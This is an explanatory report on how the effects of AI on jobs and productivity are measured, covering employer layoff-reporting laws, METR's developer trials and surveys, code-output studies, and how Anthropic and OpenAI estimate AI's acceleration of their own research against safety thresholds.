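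Anthropic draws a cautious conclusion about jobs from its data. Conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations contain more output from Claude and more messages from the user. The company argues that if people remain involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like AI assisting workers than displacing them. However, the data can only include people who still do the work, so it excludes those who have already lost their jobs.

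The same problem affects Anthropic's survey, which began in April 2026. The company linked answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, while people early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs.

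Anthropic says that the sample does not represent the general population. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employment, and the company excluded people who rarely used Claude. Someone who had handed over most of their work and then been laid off could easily be missing from the sample. The optimism among heavy users may be partly a selection effect, although heavy users may also know more about what the tools can do for them.

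It is unclear whether Anthropic would benefit commercially from evidence that Claude can replace staff, since this might attract both employers and regulation. The larger difficulty is that even a disinterested company would see only the use of its own product. Comparable records from its rivals would help, as would linking usage to payroll at the firms that buy these systems, but a baseline would still be needed. Surveys of how much time AI saves individual programmers face a related problem.

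### Laws that require employers to report

Legislators have responded to the lack of data mainly by asking employers for more of it.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York S8928 | Introduced in January 2026 | Whether AI or automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in part" |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September | Yearly figures on jobs lost, jobs created and vacancies left unfilled because of AI |
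| California SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | Whether workforce reductions are connected to AI or other technological change |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 | AI-related layoffs, for a public report |

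New York State Senate's *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (S8928, 2026) would clear up some of the confusion over New York's checkbox. Under the bill, a partial cause counts, and so does technology that "materially altered" people's duties without replacing them. This definition may be too broad, since an employer that gave everyone a chatbot and later lost a contract might have to answer yes. The employer would also have to estimate the percentage of positions affected, but only "to the extent known", so it could easily leave the number out.

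The AI Labor Information Act would go further by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, to count the positions they chose not to refill because of AI, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also report jobs that AI created, so the state could estimate the net effect. Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that both houses had passed the bill by June. In September, legislators were still urging Hochul to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

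These measures do much less to check the answers. S8928 would set up a two-year pilot to evaluate compliance and the accuracy of the data, which the current form lacks, but it does not say how officials would judge accuracy. It adds no new penalty for a wrong answer. California left its existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella describes the federal bill as requiring reports to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, and mentions no audit. Most of these employers would submit only a conclusion, without the kind of written argument that carbon developers had to submit for their baseline, so a regulator would have little to examine.

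Employers could be less likely to report honestly if admitting that technology displaced workers costs them money. Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would give workers displaced by technology a 90-day transition with pay or retraining. Employers could be fined up to $10,000 a day for willful violations. They would owe the transition only if technology caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", so they would have a financial reason to blame something else. The state would then have to prove what the employer would have done without the technology.

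California may be better placed to check, because SB 951 also requires the state's Employment Development Department to study how AI affects hiring and the workplace. The department collects payroll taxes and holds wage records for most of the state's workers. It could compare employers that attribute layoffs to AI with similar employers that don't, and see whether employment changes differently in the two groups after the layoffs.

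## Programmers estimating how much AI speeds them up

To estimate how much AI speeds them up, programmers have to judge how long a task would have taken them by hand. This seems much easier than guessing how a whole business would have gone without AI, as an employer must when it attributes a layoff to the technology. Programmers do similar programming tasks every day, and most remember working without AI.

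These programmers use AI but did not build it, so their estimates are not a developer's claims about its own product. But AI laboratories ask their own staff similar questions, and in one experiment programmers estimated how AI affected their work while researchers measured the effect. These programmers' pay did not depend on their estimates, so their errors are better evidence of honest misjudgement than a utility's overstated savings are.

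### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the experiment between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

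Each programmer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When the coin allowed AI, programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers calculated:

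change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before each task | −24% |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when it had raised it to 119. The confidence interval for the measured change ran from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

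The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time that tasks actually took, both with and without AI, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they could not observe because they did each task only once.

The economists' forecasts help to distinguish misjudgement from financial bias. The economists were mostly academics, with less obvious reason to favour AI than the machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI laboratories. Yet both groups gave almost the same answer. METR had also offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The forecasters may have relied on earlier experiments with simpler tasks. In one, programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most programming work, and that the training data for AI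 models probably included many similar examples.

### Why the programmers were slower

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked, and their output was often unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code.

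The fifth explanation was the programmers' own optimism. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could choose whether to use it, and they kept using it because they thought it was helping. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

Using AI may have felt like less work even when it took longer. Some of the programmers said it did, although Becker and colleagues considered the evidence unclear. But people who like a tool don't always believe it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite saving only 30 minutes a week.

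The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues thought that AI might substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The programmers recorded their own working times, but the researchers could compare these with the screen recordings. They also found similar results with other measures.

The gap between perception and measurement is harder to dismiss as out of date, because even with a better tool, programmers can't see how long the task would have taken without it. But the gap was measured in only 16 people, and METR later wrote that it knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 40 percentage points from every programmer's estimate.

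### When people stop working without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so AI might have made no difference. METR still believes AI was probably saving these programmers more time than the trial measured, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

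Holding back even a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

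Some programmers also submitted tasks and then failed to finish them when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI. One finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Time spent was also hard to measure because programmers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

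METR's explanation warrants some caution because programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be badly wrong. AI might have saved less time on the missing tasks than the programmers expected. Still, the trial would understate the time saved as long as the programmers had some idea of which tasks AI helped with most, and they are unlikely to have imagined all of a difference as large as two hours against 20. METR seems right that the result is probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

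A randomized trial works only while enough people agree to go without the system. As programmers come to depend on AI, the ones who agree will be less and less typical. Paying participants more might help, but the cost rises as AI improves, because they lose more time by working without it.

One way around this is to use an older AI model, rather than no AI, as the baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design meant that participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back a task. But the result only compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't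 show how much either model speeds people up compared with using no AI.

### Saving time on work that nobody would have done

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent claimed that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

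Both answers can be honest, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the other 36 hours are ordinary work that AI does not speed up. Doing the week's work without AI would have taken 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours, so the person appears to work 3.9 times as fast.

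Without AI, however, this person would have skipped the website, which would have taken 120 hours, and spent the four hours on ordinary work. If the website is worth as much as six hours of ordinary work, the week produces the equivalent of 42 hours of value instead of 40, which is a value gain of 1.05 times, compared with a speed gain of 3.9 times.

METR (2026) calls such work a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it cheap and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Its researchers distinguish three measures. The first is how much faster AI makes the tasks that someone did before they had it. The second is how much faster it makes the tasks they do now, and the third is how much more value they produce. Under simplifying assumptions:

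gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 50%. If the value of the work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

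The three measures are further apart when AI speeds up one kind of work more. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. If they overestimate how much it helps, as the programmers in the first trial did, they may spend their time badly and the ordering might not hold.

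AI companies' estimates can have the same problem. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic, who used conversations with Claude to estimate that Claude raised overall productivity by roughly 17%. They calculated that people regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% came from the requests that people brought to Claude. A translator might save that much time on one paragraph and far less on the rest of the job, so METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how long software written with AI would have taken without it. It treats its figure as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

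### What surveys can still contribute

METR looked closely at the seven people in its survey who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public results from the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted it could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

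That is a small, informal check of the most extreme answers, so it doesn't establish that the typical answer was too high. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or that trial may have made them too sceptical. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Programmers in METR's first trial believed they were getting a similar gain at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. People's estimates can therefore agree and still be wrong. The sample was also self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with unusual views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

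Other evidence suggests that programmers and vendors tend to report larger gains than independent researchers measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that perceived gains were more positive than objective measurements. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), found self-reported and vendor-reported gains at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, with the extremes about 70 percentage points apart. Part of that gap reflects differences in tools and tasks. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI had improved.

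METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap, can reach many kinds of worker, and are easy for an AI company to run internally. They can also cover questions that would be very hard to test in a trial, such as where AI has been most useful. METR advises asking about value instead of speed. It prefers surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the workers themselves, though this might not be true of a manager who has publicly promised results from AI.

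### From code to finished software

Companies can also count what programmers produce. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

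The company essentially reached its target. The average active programmer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each programmer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This left a gain of about 1.5 times.

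The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. It might have come from AI tools that the whole company shared or from something else, so He and colleagues put AI's effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the study didn't assign AI at random and the estimated average gain after a programmer started using it ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. By the last part of the study, only 36 programmers were still working without AI, which made it hard to tell what the newest models had added.

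The researchers found no sign that programmers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Programmers were therefore probably producing more code, but these checks don't establish what the code was worth.

Each code reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews made up much of the difference. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but slower damage could have gone unnoticed. Programmers who estimate their own time savings could easily overlook the extra work for their colleagues.

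A larger study traced how much of the extra code became finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. The effects of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, were:

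| Output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have transformed programming when output is measured in lines of code, but to have improved it only moderately when output is measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build only for their own use.

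In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The increase in completed tasks and projects was small and not statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the agents that companies adopted later that year.

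## AI laboratories estimating how much their models speed up AI research

AI laboratories ask their own researchers how much AI speeds up their work, much as METR asked programmers, and the researchers are no better able to tell how their work would have gone without it. But their answers matter more, because if AI models speed up AI research, the research could produce better models that speed it up further, and capabilities might improve faster than anyone could make the models safe. Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions if the acceleration becomes large enough.

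### A threshold at twice the expected rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

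Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if AI capabilities improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

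Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year would bring the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic can look up how fast AI improved in the past, but it has to estimate the counterfactual rate, which is how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help, even though AI writes most of its code. The two rates can also differ. Suppose capabilities improved by 10 points a year on some index before AI helped with research. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it is still 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold has not been crossed because progress is no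 faster than it was before AI helped.

Anthropic settled this case when it revised the threshold's definition in July. It explained that it wants the threshold to capture runaway self-improvement, and that if progress were steady or slowing, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue. That aim is reasonable, but it means AI could have a large counterfactual impact on research for years without reaching the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it had already revised the definition once, in April.

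The July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about the general habit, and expects laboratories to rewrite or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

A model that crosses the threshold would mean extra work for Anthropic, and possibly delays. The company plans, among other things, to take on ambitious security projects and to log all critical AI development work so that AI can search the logs for problems. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it has promised to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained.

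A high estimate could therefore require Anthropic to spend time and money, but it could also impress investors and potential recruits, since a model that speeds up the company's own research is probably valuable to customers too. It would also support Anthropic's public warnings that AI may soon be able to build its successors. Outsiders could guess that California's utilities would overestimate their savings, because the utilities always earned more by claiming larger ones. Anthropic's incentives conflict, so outsiders can't tell from those alone whether its estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

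### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low because the company's most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still far from able to automate the company's research. Anthropic's usual tests no longer gave much support to this conclusion. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being as good as an entry-level researcher.

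Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

METR reviewed the argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance that the model could replace a junior colleague at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported a unanimous no, although a 40% chance is hard to reconcile with a very low risk.

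The answers were also less unanimous than they looked. Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

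METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so answers that mistakenly implied a lower risk would have gone uncorrected. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level, and the main question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

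METR also objected to drawing this conclusion from the survey, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone entirely. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might become much faster even if people still chose what to study.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the model's release, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but rested on inadequate evidence.

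Some of these faults are easy to fix. METR recommended adding an answer option such as "below 1%", asking more people and using neutral wording. It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal an acceleration earlier, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer.

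The same 16 people estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Anthropic noted that this was lower than in its earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users, so the difference looks like a selection effect.

### Four times the output, eight times the code

Anthropic polled a larger group in March 2026, after giving staff access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent, out of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, estimated producing about four times as much output as they would have without any AI.

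The survey question was better than many because it asked about projects that people would have been working on anyway, which should exclude the low-value work that METR calls Cadillac tasks. But to answer it properly, a researcher has to imagine a whole working week without AI and leave out any work that AI made tempting. Anthropic suspected that many respondents had not thought carefully about this. It still found the overall claim plausible, but expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", partly because METR's trial had shown that programmers could overestimate the time AI saved them.

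Anthropic also counted lines of code and found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The gap between code and releases on GitHub, described in the previous section, supports this caution.

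In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on it, so counting those four years as time saved overstates the gain, as in METR's website example.

The results of Anthropic's test of research judgment depended heavily on which cases it used. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic then tried 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic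 reported both results and warned against treating the first as a fair comparison between people and models.

Anthropic had first published the fourfold figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanies a new model, with little explanation. Ryan Greenblatt criticised it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood is an AI safety research group. He complained that outsiders could not tell what question the staff had answered or how far the company believed the result. At the time Mythos Preview was not publicly available, so nobody outside could easily check. Anthropic later supplied the number of respondents and the gist of the question, but "four times as productive" can still mean several things:

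| Meaning | What the company would have without AI |
|---|---|
| Serial acceleration | The same staff, each working four times as fast at everything |
| Parallel acceleration | Four times as many staff with similar skills |
| Speed on current work | The same tasks as last week, taking four times as long |

Greenblatt points out that making everyone four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many people, because a larger staff has to divide the work and some steps must wait for others. The speedup on current work, like METR's gain on new tasks, can be much higher than either.

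His own guess, made with low confidence, was that AI provided a serial acceleration of about 1.55 times. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced that the true figure was 4, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of AI progress. Making researchers four times as fast would speed up progress by less than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. If they have four times as many ideas but can run no more experiments, many ideas will have to wait to be tested.

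Greenblatt describes this with a simple formula:

speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Quadrupling both labour and computing power makes research four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

Research is also only one source of AI progress. The rest comes from using more computing power to train the models themselves, which faster researchers do not affect. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and a third to larger training runs:

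speed of AI progress = 2/3 × speed of research + 1/3

Speeding up labour fourfold therefore makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to but below the threshold of two. With Greenblatt's own estimate of a 1.55-fold acceleration, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.55 is a judgment. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they give quite different answers:

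| Exponent on labour | Speed of research if labour is 4 times as fast | Speed of AI progress | Labour speed needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Even if a perfect survey found that Anthropic's staff were working at four times their normal speed, the company could be well short of its threshold or already past it, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

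Greenblatt quotes a higher estimate from Anthropic, that doubling overall progress in this way would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it had observed, which implies about 40 times. In his formula, a figure of 40 requires an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value he considers plausible. He understood that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about eight times. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey would have to show a fortyfold gain, since the answers did not measure any quantity precisely. Greenblatt thought the company should either explain its model publicly or let an outsider review it. Anthropic had published far less about the acceleration it thinks is needed to cross the threshold than about the acceleration it measures, although the two matter equally.

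### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid surveys by working from the increase in code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. He assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and meetings:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

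Kwa found that the rise in output implied by an eightfold rise in code depends surprisingly little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because researchers would adjust how they spend their time. If code were of little use without more of the other work, they would spend less time coding. Code could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, and the time this freed would still raise output 2.75 times. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. AI would then need to make coding only about four times as fast for code to rise eightfold, and output would rise about 3.1 times.

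The share of time spent coding matters more. With β at one third, the same formula gives 2, and with β at 0.3 it gives about 1.9. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure about it.

The eight in the formula may also be too high. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa divided Anthropic's figure by 1.83, the middle of that range, which leaves an increase by a factor of about 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, as he then assumed, researchers' output would have risen by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Some of the code may be barely useful, and people may write more of it because using AI is fun.

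Kwa thinks these problems are unlikely to bring the gain below 2, and his central estimate is 2.5. This seems a little overconfident, because correcting only for wordy code brings the estimate to around 2, and a lower share of time spent coding would reduce it further. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

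His estimate is much higher than Greenblatt's 1.55, although Greenblatt made his a few months earlier and Anthropic's output of code was rising quickly. The two disagree less about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed of 2.5 makes AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.2 for his own figure of 1.55. Even with an exponent of 0.7, progress would be only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's view that it had not reached its threshold by mid-2026 is therefore consistent with both outsiders' estimates, even though its own surveys were weak.

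Kwa still found the situation alarming. He expected AI to double the speed of research once it made researchers about 3.5 times as fast, which he thought could happen within a year or so. His figure of 3.5 is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3 because he considered only research and left out progress that comes from larger training runs.

The threshold also ignores acceleration from other causes. Kwa imagines that a laboratory's computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI doubles the speed of its research. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra computing power would speed up research by a further factor of 2.5, making it about five times as fast. The laboratory would only just have reached a doubling due to AI, but the world would have to cope with the whole increase.

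### What the laboratories reported later in 2026

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident than before, partly because its tests based on set tasks no longer registered gains. When a model already gets nearly full marks, a better one cannot score much higher. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on judgment as its estimate gets closer to the threshold.

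In September 2026, Anthropic used another measure in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Those models may have been consistent from month to month, but they could share a bias about what counts as leading the work, and the company has a stake in both the rating model and the one being rated.

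The share of work that AI leads is hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work that staff would otherwise have done, and they spent no time supervising it, they could do about 1.35 times as much in the same time (1 ÷ 0.74). Supervision would lower that figure, and help from Claude on the other 74% would raise it.

OpenAI published figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

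Most of OpenAI's figures described how much its staff used AI. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Because an agent can run for hours on a task that fails or that nobody badly needed, this ratio does not mean that the company had gained the equivalent of three extra people for each employee.

The signs of faster research were harder to interpret. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Fewer of them were asking for help in an internal support channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably increase less than its measures of activity, because the tasks AI does worst take up a growing share of people's time.

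Its success rates for agents left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Those may well be the more open-ended tasks, in which case leaving them out would make agents look better. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

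The time an agent saves depends on how long researchers spend instructing it and checking its work, as well as on its success rate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and it completes five. If instructions and checks take half an hour per task, the total is 20 hours (5 for instructions and checks, and 15 for redoing the failures) instead of 30. If they take an hour and a half per task, the total is 30 hours and the agent has saved no time.

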